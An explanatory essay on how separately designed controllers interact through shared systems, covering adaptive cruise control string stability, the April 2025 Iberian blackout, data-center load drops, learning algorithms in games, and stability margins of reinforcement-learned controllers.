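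None of this rules out a runaway across exchanges. Garcia Seuma measured only the loop within Hyperliquid, but traders keep prices on different exchanges close together, so forced sales on one exchange can trigger liquidations on another. The gains then add up, as they do for controllers acting on the same quantity. If four other exchanges each had as many positions at risk as Hyperliquid, and a dollar of sales on any of the five lowered the shared price by the same amount, the total gain would be about 0.98, just below the point of runaway.

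The data needed for a real calculation are hard to get. Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, as Garcia Seuma explains in an earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). Without commercial data, researchers have to infer minute-by-minute forced selling on Binance from its effects on trading and on the number of open contracts.

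## What happens when separately built controllers share a power grid or a road?

A car with adaptive cruise control measures its distance from the car ahead and the difference in speed, then accelerates or brakes to keep a set gap. A carmaker can check that its car settles at the right gap behind a car moving at a steady speed. But a line of such cars can still turn light braking by one car into a sharp slowdown farther back.

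### String stability

A line of cars is *string stable* if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. Suppose the first car slows by 3 mph and each car behind it slows by 10% more than the one in front. The 20th car behind the first then slows by 3 × 1.1²⁰, or about 20 mph. No driver would notice anything odd about their own car, because it slowed only slightly more than the one in front.

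Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. A test car followed a lead car through planned speed changes, and the researchers fitted a simple rule to its behavior:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the car covers in T seconds. If the sensors had no delay, a line of identical cars following this rule would be string stable only if

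k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With the fitted values, the left side is between 0.3 and 0.9 for every car at both its shortest and longest following-distance settings. Gunter and colleagues included sensor delay, which makes the condition stricter, and found all seven cars string unstable at both settings.

Longer gaps help, but they have to be large. At its shortest setting, one of the sedans had a T of 0.82 seconds and a delay of 0.95 seconds. With the same gains and delay, it would need a T of at least 3.5 seconds. At 50 mph, that would lengthen the gap from about 26 meters to 86, and other drivers would probably keep pulling into it.

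The researchers then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a lead car traveling at 50 mph. The lead car slowed to 44 mph, and each sedan braked harder than the one before it. The last fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or about 23% per car. The fitted model underestimated the instability, predicting that the last car would slow only to about 34 mph.

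A string-unstable car doesn't amplify every disturbance. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, tested a 2015 electric car and calculated that moderately long lines of these cars would still damp some disturbances. Human drivers also create traffic jams without an external cause, and the tests of the 2018 models did not compare the cars with human drivers, so cruise control could be string unstable and still improve traffic.

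On an open road, the cars form a chain, not a feedback loop, because the lead car does not react to the cars behind it. A swing in speed grows as it passes down the line, but each car can return to its normal speed afterward. On a circular track, the first car follows the last, which closes the loop. If 20 cars each amplify a swing by 10%, it returns to the first car 6.7 times as large. Adding one car that passes on only a tenth of the swing reduces that to 0.67 times its original size, and the swing dies out.

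Stern and colleagues reported a similar experiment on a circular track in 2018, in which, according to Gunter and colleagues, a single autonomous car eliminated the stop-and-go waves. On an open road, the benefit of one smoothing car would fade along the line of cars behind it. If that car passed on a tenth of a disturbance and each ordinary car behind it amplified the disturbance by 10%, the disturbance would return to its original size after about 24 ordinary cars. At the 23% growth per car in the sedan test, that would take about 11.

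### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

In a power grid, controllers affect one another through voltage and frequency. At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off power to more than 50 million people for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. It was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 20, 2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators.

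Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one may produce it (Bialek 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

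Two oscillations preceded the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia swung 0.63 times a second. From 12:19 to 12:22, Iberian generators swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a pattern operators already knew. Operators reconnected ten transmission lines and cut exports to France, and both oscillations died down.

These measures also raised the voltage. The reconnected lines took over some of the flow on other lines, and lower exports reduced the flow across Spain, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltages were low during the oscillations. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, wrote that the measures were intended to increase the voltage and were necessary to correct the oscillation, in a report quoted in Grid Strategies' *A review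 of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*.

At 12:32 the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was still below 420 kilovolts. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's account of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
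| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects and the system collapses |

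Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a *fixed power factor*, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts absorbs only 10 units when it cuts production to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage is already too high. A plant controlling voltage would absorb more to bring the voltage down. The reductions at 12:32 therefore pushed the voltage up when it was already high.

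Plants also have protection devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high. A disconnected plant absorbs no reactive power, and the lines that carried its output become less loaded. Both effects raise the voltage at the remaining plants, so more of them disconnect.

A protection device acts only once, so it can't oscillate by itself, but thousands of them with slightly different thresholds behave together like one controller with a gain. In an invented example, losing 100 megawatts raises the voltage by 0.5 kilovolts, and each extra kilovolt disconnects another 150 megawatts. This is the same kind of loop as forced selling on a crypto exchange. Its gain is 0.75, so an initial loss of 100 megawatts grows to 400 before it stops. If each kilovolt disconnects 250 megawatts instead, the gain is 1.25 and the losses keep growing. Having many thresholds close together is dangerous because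 each kilovolt then disconnects more megawatts, which raises the gain.

Automatic load shedding, the grid's last line of defense, disconnects customers when frequency falls, which normally means that the grid has too little generation. It worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but this emergency came from high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American electricity research institute, notes that such schemes can sometimes make overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, as disconnecting a power plant does.

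### Which causes were controller interactions?

The clearest case of runaway feedback was the loop between voltage and disconnections. Damping the oscillations and limiting the voltage also interacted, although people made those decisions. The same lines and reactors affected both the oscillations and the voltage, so correcting one problem worsened the other.

The 0.63 Hz oscillation is harder to classify because accounts of its cause differ. Bialek attributes it to the controls of one renewable plant, which the official reports do not name. On that account, a single controller was at fault, as with Jenkin's governor. But an engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* says the converter problems interacted with other generating equipment in the area.

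Most of the panel's other causes made the voltage loop stronger or left too little to oppose it:

- Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, so there was almost no gap between permitted operation and disconnection.
- Some plants had protection thresholds below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.
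- Several large conventional generators, which were supposed to control voltage, supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time.
- Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators mostly could not see or control, also disconnected at high voltage.

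According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. This counts against the popular explanation that the grid failed simply because it had too few rotating machines.

The account of the cascade is still partly a reconstruction. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) says the panel could not establish why most of the generators in the first trips disconnected, though overvoltage protection was responsible for some. Owners told the panel they had no fault records for certain plants, according to passages of the report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). Many events also happened too close together for the panel to determine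 their exact order. Although the physics of the loop is well understood, nobody can say exactly how much of the early loss came from it.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel's report leaves the question of liability to the national authorities. The panel's leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators that the blackout did not affect. But its 49 members, listed in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, included people from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, which both had a stake in the outcome.

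EPRI's review has the opposite problem, because the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for it and supplied much of its data. EPRI also declines to assign blame, but its observations mostly concern how Red Eléctrica ran the grid. Fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for April 28 than for any other day in 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Operators performed more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which EPRI says can make it harder for them to understand the system's state.

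The panel calls the damping measures successful, but EPRI concludes that they were relatively ineffective because it estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations. That estimate is weak evidence, since any oscillation of steady size has almost no damping while it lasts. A better argument for EPRI's conclusion is that several oscillations occurred that morning, which suggests the operators were suppressing them without fixing the cause.

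Even the state of the grid earlier that day is in dispute. Enlit reports that Red Eléctrica described conditions as normal until demand began rising between about 6 and 7 a.m., while the Spanish ministry's report says oscillations were detectable from 6 a.m.

The blackout also started an argument about renewable energy. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said the problem was voltage control "regardless of the type of generation". Bialek is more critical of Spain's energy policy, arguing that Spain focused on adding renewables and paid less attention to adapting how it ran the grid. These positions are compatible, because inverters can control voltage, and Portugal and Great Britain already used renewable plants for this, but Spain's rules did not require it. Many of the plants followed the rules, so the design of those rules deserves a good deal of the blame.

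### Data centers that leave the grid together

Losing customers can also disturb a grid, as losing generators did in Spain. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost at once. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces most of the loss to two automatic systems that worked as intended.

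At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Equipment at each end of the line disconnected it and then tried three times to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Many data centers count such dips, and typically switch the whole site to backup power after three within a minute, until somebody reconnects it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours.

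The timing of the dips mattered more than their number. The original fault and the first reconnection attempt, which both ends of the line made at once, caused two dips about half a second apart. The second and third rounds caused two dips each, because the two ends tried about five seconds apart. If the line's equipment had waited more than a minute between rounds, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and counters with the typical setting would not have acted. Neither the utility nor the data centers had an obvious reason to consider the other's settings.

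This was a synchronized reaction and not a runaway, because the data centers responded to the reconnection attempts but did not cause more of them by leaving the grid. Afterward the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and the voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level. Operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage, and the frequency returned to normal in about four minutes.

A feedback loop would form if the disconnection caused other equipment to disconnect. The rise in voltage might disconnect more data centers, and if each loss of 1,000 megawatts caused a further loss of more than 1,000, the losses would keep growing. The higher voltage might instead disconnect generators, as in Spain. That would bring the frequency back down but could push the voltage higher still.

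Reconnection could create another feedback loop. If all the sites reconnected automatically at once, the sudden load might cause a voltage dip deep enough to send them back to backup power, and the cycle could repeat. Manual reconnection makes this less likely, though NERC warns that reconnecting so much load in an uncontrolled way could cause problems in future.

The events are getting larger. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, puts another loss, on February 17, 2025, at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 megawatts, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line caused about 3,800 megawatts of load to switch to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such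 transfer PJM has experienced and says the likely cause is how the loads respond to voltage dips.

PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes that the standards allow. The chair of its operating committee complained that the data centers were disconnecting too early after an ordinary fault. Disconnecting early makes sense for an owner because it protects the computers, while the grid bears most of the risk.

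Like data centers, some cryptocurrency mines reduce their consumption during faults, and NERC (2026) has published a separate review of them. Grid operators can't calculate how close the system is to runaway feedback until they know the voltage at which each large customer disconnects.

### Automated electricity prices

Prices can connect controllers on a grid as well. In a *transactive* system, batteries, water heaters and air conditioners use less electricity when its price rises, and the price depends on how much they use. This is meant to be negative feedback, but it can overcorrect if the devices respond to an out-of-date price.

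Suppose the price is $10 above its normal level, and the devices respond by using 60 megawatts less. If every 10 megawatts of reduced demand lowers the next price by $2, the new price is $12 below normal. The loop gain is −1.2, so the swing keeps growing until the devices have no more demand to shift or the price reaches a limit.

With half as many devices, the gain would be −0.6 and the swing would die out. A trial in a few hundred homes could therefore look stable even if the swing would grow once the whole city joined.

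Such oscillations have occurred in practice. In *Grid Structure Loops*, an essay on how grid controls fit together, Taft says that prices oscillated in field trials of transactive systems, and that limits on how much solar power customers could feed into local grids oscillated too. Taft names no trials and gives no measurements, so the essay is evidence that the problem exists but not of how large or common it is.

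Taft attributes runaway feedback on the grid to loops that nobody designed. These can form when several companies each control some of the batteries and solar panels in one neighborhood, because their actions affect one another through the shared wires. Delays also add up when instructions pass through several organizations. Taft considers cycles of 15 minutes or less the most likely to cause trouble, while programs that schedule demand a day ahead may never have the problem.

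## Do algorithms that learn from one another settle down?

Most of the controllers described so far follow fixed rules. The gain of company A's load balancer in Ford's example stays the same from day to day, so an engineer who knew both programs could calculate whether they were stable together. A program that learns while it runs keeps changing its own rule. When two such programs act on the same servers, they form a second feedback loop, because each learns partly from data produced by the other's actions.

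Most learning methods assume that the environment stays the same, and that more data therefore gives a better estimate. Suppose A's load balancer learns over a week that server 1 slows down under heavy load, while B's program learns to speed up whichever server is busiest. A's records no longer describe how the servers behave. When A's program adapts, B's records go out of date too. Researchers call this kind of change *non-stationarity*. Throwing away old data helps only partly, because a program with fewer measurements reacts more to noise.

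Game theory describes where such mutual adjustment could stop. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the earlier example of two shops, a price of $33.33 at both is a Nash equilibrium. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, provided the players may choose their moves at random. But learning programs may settle elsewhere, as the pricing algorithms that keep prices above the competitive level do, or never settle.

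### Two learners with opposite goals

Suppose one program controls a number x and another controls y. The payoff is x times y, which the first program tries to lower and the second tries to raise. Each program measures how the payoff changes with its own number (the gradient) and takes a small step in the direction it prefers. With a step size of 0.1, the rules are:

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

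The only equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. Squaring and adding the two rules shows that each step multiplies x² + y² by 1.01, so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, per step and doubles in about 139 steps. The pair spirals outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

Smaller steps don't stop the spiral. With a step size of 0.01, the distance still doubles, but it takes nearly 14,000 steps.

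The *extragradient method* fixes this. Each program computes a trial step, measures the gradient at the point the two trial steps would reach, and uses that gradient to move from its original position. From x = 1 and y = 0, the plain method leaves x at 1, because the gradient for x is zero, while y rises to 0.1. The extragradient method instead measures the gradient for x at y = 0.1, so the first program lowers x to 0.99. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 − 0.01 + 0.0001, or 0.9901, so the distance from the origin shrinks.

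| Programs that look ahead | Long-run result with a step size of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | distance doubles in about 139 steps |
| Only one | the pair circles forever at about the same distance |
| Both | distance halves in about 139 steps |

A firm that adopts the method alone can therefore stop the swings from growing but can't make them die out. The same thing happens if the programs take turns, so that one always responds to the other's latest move.

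On a live system, a trial step may be a real change in a price or a voltage. *Optimistic* methods avoid trial steps. Each program instead predicts the next gradient by doubling the latest one and subtracting the one before. If both programs do this, the distance in the example halves in about 137 steps. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists both approaches among those proven to converge in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

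### Why a steady average is not enough

When only one program looks ahead, x and y swing around zero forever, but their averages approach zero. If y rises by 0.1x at each step, the sum of all past values of x is ten times the total change in y. Since y stays roughly between −1 and 1, the average of x over 10,000 steps is within about 0.001 of zero.

Many guarantees for learning algorithms concern averages like this one. A learner's *regret* is how much better it would have done by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average strategies come close to a Nash equilibrium. A weaker result, which Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call a folk result, holds for other games. The frequencies of play approach a set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which no player would gain by committing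 in advance to one fixed action.

*Last-iterate convergence* is a stronger property, in which the algorithms' current strategies approach equilibrium. According to Milionis and colleagues, strong guarantees on averages can hold even when actual play diverges, cycles or is chaotic.

Swings affect equipment even when the average is steady. A current that alternates between 0 and 200 amperes has an average of 100, but it heats a cable twice as much as a steady 100 amperes would, because heating depends on the square of the current. Protection devices like those in the Iberian blackout respond to voltage peaks, regardless of the hourly average.

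### Shared roads and faster learning

Learning ought to be easiest when the players' interests are aligned. In a *potential game*, a single quantity falls whenever any one player makes a change that improves its own outcome, so all the players are in effect minimizing that quantity. Congestion games, in which users share roads or servers that slow down as more people use them, are potential games.

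Suppose two roads have delays proportional to their traffic, and the delays are equal when 30% of drivers take the narrow road and 70% the wide one. Each day, the drivers' navigation programs shift some of them toward the road that was faster. The programs use *multiplicative weights*, a standard learning rule that reduces the probability of each option by a percentage that depends on its cost. Under this rule, each day multiplies a small deviation from the 30% share by

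1 − 0.3 × 0.7 × a

Here a increases with the learning rate and is proportional to total traffic. The deviation dies out only if a is below about 9.5. This is the same limit as in the two-server model, where the total gain had to be below 2.

If a is 6, the factor is −0.26 and the traffic settles quickly. If traffic doubles, a becomes 12 and the factor becomes −1.52. The swing grows until the narrow road's share alternates between about 54% and 6%, although nobody has changed the programs. The average share is still 30%, and the average delay on each road is the same as at equilibrium with that traffic. But total travel time is 27% higher, because each road is slowest on the days when most drivers use it.

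*Chaos* can follow at higher values. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating cycle, and a tiny difference at the start can lead to a large one later. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) shows that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the system becomes unstable when demand is high enough. Enough demand makes the system chaotic if the two roads differ, but unstable without chaos if they are identical.

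Those proofs assumed that all the drivers learn at the same rate from the same starting point. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) allows any mixture of fast and slow learners. It proves that the population settles at an equilibrium if everyone learns slowly enough, but becomes chaotic if the roads differ and everyone learns fast enough, so variety among the learners doesn't prevent chaos. In one simulation with 999 types of learner, behavior within each type was erratic, but the average costs of the two roads quickly converged.

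*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that when learners gradually discount old costs, chaos begins only at a much higher intensity of learning. Without discounting, old costs accumulate, so a program in the road example keeps pushing drivers away from a road that was slow long ago.

### What the negative results rule out

Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) examined *fictitious play*, in which each player assumes the other will keep choosing each move as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. Berger notes that Robinson had proved in 1951 that the average frequencies of the players' moves settle in every two-player zero-sum game. Shapley found games with three moves per player where they don't. In one version, the moves are arranged in a circle, and the first player scores by matching the second, while the second scores by being one move further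 round. The players chase each other round the circle, repeating each move for longer and longer, so the average frequencies never settle. The example rules out fictitious play as a general method, but it doesn't rule out other learning rules.

People seem to do somewhat better. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* describes experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly played one of two such games, including one that theory predicted would be unstable. Their choices cycled strongly, but average play was close to equilibrium in every version.

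*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) found chaos when two reinforcement learners played rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, the two strategies circle the equilibrium, where each player chooses each move a third of the time. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) explains that chaos appears for some starting points once ties slightly favor one player. In the simulations of *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020), the ordinary game also became chaotic when three learners all played one another.

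So these learners may not settle even when the game is small or zero-sum. Bielawski and colleagues point out that, despite this chaos, the players' average payoffs are still as good as at equilibrium. Chaos on the shared roads, by contrast, makes everybody lose time.

The theorem closest to the case of independent makers comes from Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning rule *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on the other players' current strategies. They proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule based only on current strategies can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with exactly one equilibrium are considered.

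One version of the proof uses three players in a ring, each with two moves. Each player wants its move to differ from the next player's, and at equilibrium all three choose at random with equal odds. Suppose players 2 and 3 are at equal odds and player 1's odds are slightly uneven. If player 3's payoffs were slightly different, this position would be the equilibrium, so a convergent rule would have to leave player 1 there. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so its rule must leave it there in the original game too. The same argument applies to the other two, so no player corrects its own small deviation. The growth rates of the system's three modes then add up to zero, so they can't all be negative.

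Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't cover zero-sum or two-player potential games, where a player can infer the other's payoffs from its own. It also doesn't rule out rules that stay near equilibrium most of the time. But the known rules of that type repeatedly move away from equilibrium, which could be unacceptable on a power grid.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the secrecy condition and let players know everything about one another. They described a game in which each player has three moves and the equilibria form a closed ring. In this game, no deterministic rule that depends only on the current strategies and stays put at every equilibrium can converge to the ring from every starting point. They define convergence strictly, requiring a single measure that falls at every moment until play reaches equilibrium and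 has the same value everywhere on the ring.

A ring of equilibria requires exact coincidences among the payoffs, so almost no games have one. For nearly all other games, the same paper gives a rule that works by computing an equilibrium and moving directly toward it. But nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium in general.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the difficulty of finding equilibria is the real barrier to convergence. They conjecture that no learning rule that always converges can be easy to compute at each step unless finding equilibria is itself easy, which most computer scientists doubt. They confirm this sort of difficulty for two families of rules and show that a very common style of proof is unlikely to settle the general question.

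### How common is failure?

An impossibility theorem can be proved with a single game in which learning fails, so it doesn't show how often learning fails. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 moves per player. Strategies tended to settle when the game was nearly zero-sum and the players had short memories. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most complex cases, a player could ignore a move for a long time, giving it a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly choose it often.

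In this model, adding players narrows the range of settings in which learning converges. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that this range shrinks to nothing as the number of players goes to infinity.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with a *pure* equilibrium, in which nobody needs to choose at random. When there are many players with few moves each, a simple rule finds such an equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of these games. At each turn, every player either switches to its best reply or, with some fixed probability, keeps its current move. These random delays help because sometimes only one player moves and the others can respond to it, which breaks up cycles of simultaneous overcorrection. This finding is compatible with the previous result, which covers different games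 and different rules.

### Speed, information and delay

Making one learner much slower than the other, the time-scale separation described earlier, can also stop a swing. Suppose the best reply of x is to equal y, and the best reply of y is −1.2 times x. If both programs jump to their best replies at once, the deviation reverses sign and grows by 20% every two rounds. If x instead moves only a tenth of the way each round while y still jumps, y stays close to its best reply and the deviation shrinks by about 26% a round.

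Slowing one program doesn't stop a steady drift. If y's best reply is +1.2 times x, slowing x in the same way still leaves growth of 1.8% a round. In the example with payoff xy, reducing one program's step size only slows the spiral.

Recent theory has concentrated on last-iterate convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to convert an algorithm whose average strategies converge into one whose current strategies converge. It covers all two-player games with finitely many moves and some games with more players. In essence, each learner runs the old algorithm in the background and acts on its running average. This is a drawback for a controller, because after 10,000 rounds a new result moves the average by only one part in 10,000, so the program hardly responds if demand changes. Multiplicative weights has a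 similar limitation, because its low-regret guarantee requires a learning rate that shrinks toward zero.

Convergence can also be extremely slow when a learner sees only its own rewards, a realistic assumption for controllers from different makers. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a method whose error after T rounds is roughly proportional to 1/T^(1/4) for a broad class of zero-sum problems. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that, if the opponent's moves stay hidden, no method can guarantee a faster rate for the root-mean-square error, even in games where each player has only two possible moves. At this rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, so a pair of controllers that reached a given error in a day would need about 27 years.

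Proofs in continuous time need particular caution because they may not hold for algorithms that update in discrete steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three learning models that become identical as their steps shrink toward zero. With steps of ordinary size, the models' behavior can differ drastically, from convergence to chaos, even in symmetric games with two players and two moves.

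Most of these theorems also assume that payoffs stay fixed and depend only on current choices. In a server fleet, earlier decisions leave queues that affect later payoffs, and measurements arrive late. Even a short delay can stop a method from converging. In the example with payoff xy, suppose both programs use the extragradient method but calculate their steps from values of x and y that are one step old. The distance from equilibrium then grows by a factor of √1.01 a step, the same as when neither program looked ahead.

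## How does a learned controller change the stability margin?

A learned controller gets its rule from training rather than from an engineer. If training ends before deployment, the rule stays fixed, so the controller has a gain margin and a phase margin like any other. These margins may be tiny, because a controller can score very well in training and still be close to instability.

In *optimal control*, an engineer writes down a model of the system and a cost function, then calculates the controller that minimizes the cost. In the standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the system is linear, the cost adds up squared errors and squared control effort, and random noise affects both the system and its sensors. If the controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal controller is guaranteed a phase margin of at least 60° and a gain margin of a factor of 2. *Guaranteed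 margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

Doyle used a system with two state variables and one sensor to prove that changing the noise and the objective function can make an optimal controller's stability margin arbitrarily small. The controller estimates what the sensor can't measure by using a model to predict the effect of its own commands. If the commands turn out slightly stronger or weaker than the model assumes, the controller acts on wrong estimates. A neighboring controller that reacts to the same commands also changes their effect.

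### Why reinforcement learning inherits the problem

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) applied reinforcement learning to a version of Doyle's example, giving higher rewards for lower LQG cost. Their program started from 30,000 random settings, improved each of them step by step, and kept the best.

| Controller | Cost | Unstable if gain falls by | Unstable if gain rises by | Phase margin |
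|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 137,300 | 2.0% | 0.07% | 0.07° |
| Learned | 148,800 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.33° |

The learned controller performed within about 8% of the optimum, but the loop would become unstable if a neighboring controller responded to the same measurement in the same way, even a little more than 1% as strongly. A delay of a thousandth of an oscillation's cycle would also make the loop unstable. More training would have brought the learned controller closer to the optimal one, which has even smaller stability margins.

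Adding noise during training doesn't help in this example. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that the margins shrink as the random disturbances grow, because noise enters from outside the loop, while a model error changes the loop itself. A neighboring controller that reacts to the learned one is also part of the loop, so training with noise may prepare the learned controller poorly for it.

Multiplying the controller's commands by a random factor during training, such as a number between 0.6 and 1.4, gave better results. A wider range of factors produced a larger stability margin but also a higher cost. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) instead uses a risk-sensitive cost, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The controller that minimizes this cost also passes a small-gain test for a limited mismatch between the simulation and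 the real system.

Designers can also train a controller on the assumption that it will always have neighbors. In the two-server model, a program that learns alone to remove the imbalance as fast as possible will learn a gain of 1, which is too high beside an identical neighbor. If A's program trains beside versions of B's program with gains spread evenly from 0 to 1.5, the gain that minimizes the next minute's average squared imbalance is 0.25. A's program is then stable with any of those neighbors, but by itself it removes only a quarter of the imbalance each minute.

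### Steep responses, late answers and unfamiliar conditions

A neural network can respond gently to most changes in its input and sharply to a few. Its *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it, so it measures the network's sharpest response.

Suppose A's learned program removes half of any imbalance up to 10 points, then 1.5 points for each further point between 10 and 12. B's program has a gain of 0.6. When the imbalance is near zero, the total gain is 1.1, which is safe. If new requests keep the imbalance at around 11 points, the total gain is 2.1 and small deviations grow by 10% a minute. They stop growing just outside the 10-to-12-point range, but the imbalance keeps swinging by about 1.1 points either way. An engineer who checked only what share of an 11-point imbalance A's program removes would get 59%, which looks safe.

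Inference, the computation of a network's output, adds delay. Suppose A's program learned its gain of 1 in a simulator that applied its outputs immediately. If the outputs arrive a minute late in real operation, the imbalance swings forever even without a neighbor. Few networks take a minute, but for a controller that acts 50 times a second, 20 milliseconds of computing is a full step of delay. Installing a larger, slower network can therefore reduce the stability margin even if it computes the same outputs as the old one.

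A network's response outside its training data may be almost arbitrary. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the data, such a network's output follows straight lines whose slopes the data barely constrain. If A's program was trained on imbalances of up to 20 points, its gain at 40 might be close to zero or dangerously high. The imbalance could reach 40 because a neighbor pushed it there or because a swing that began within the training range grew.

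An engineer can measure a network's margins without understanding how the network works. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to estimate gain and delay margins experimentally, by adding artificial gain or delay and checking whether the controller still succeeds. For a nonlinear system, the result is valid only near the conditions of the experiment, so a measurement at a 5-point imbalance would miss the steep range at 11.

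### Retraining and continuous adaptation

Retraining can change a controller's gain after the owners of neighboring controllers have tuned theirs. Suppose company A's program has a gain of 0.6 and company B has tuned its own to 1.2. The total is 1.8, so the imbalance dies out. Retraining then raises the gain of A's program to 0.9. The new version does better in A's tests because, running alone, it removes 90% of the imbalance each minute instead of 60%. But the total is now 2.1, and the imbalance doubles in a little over seven minutes.

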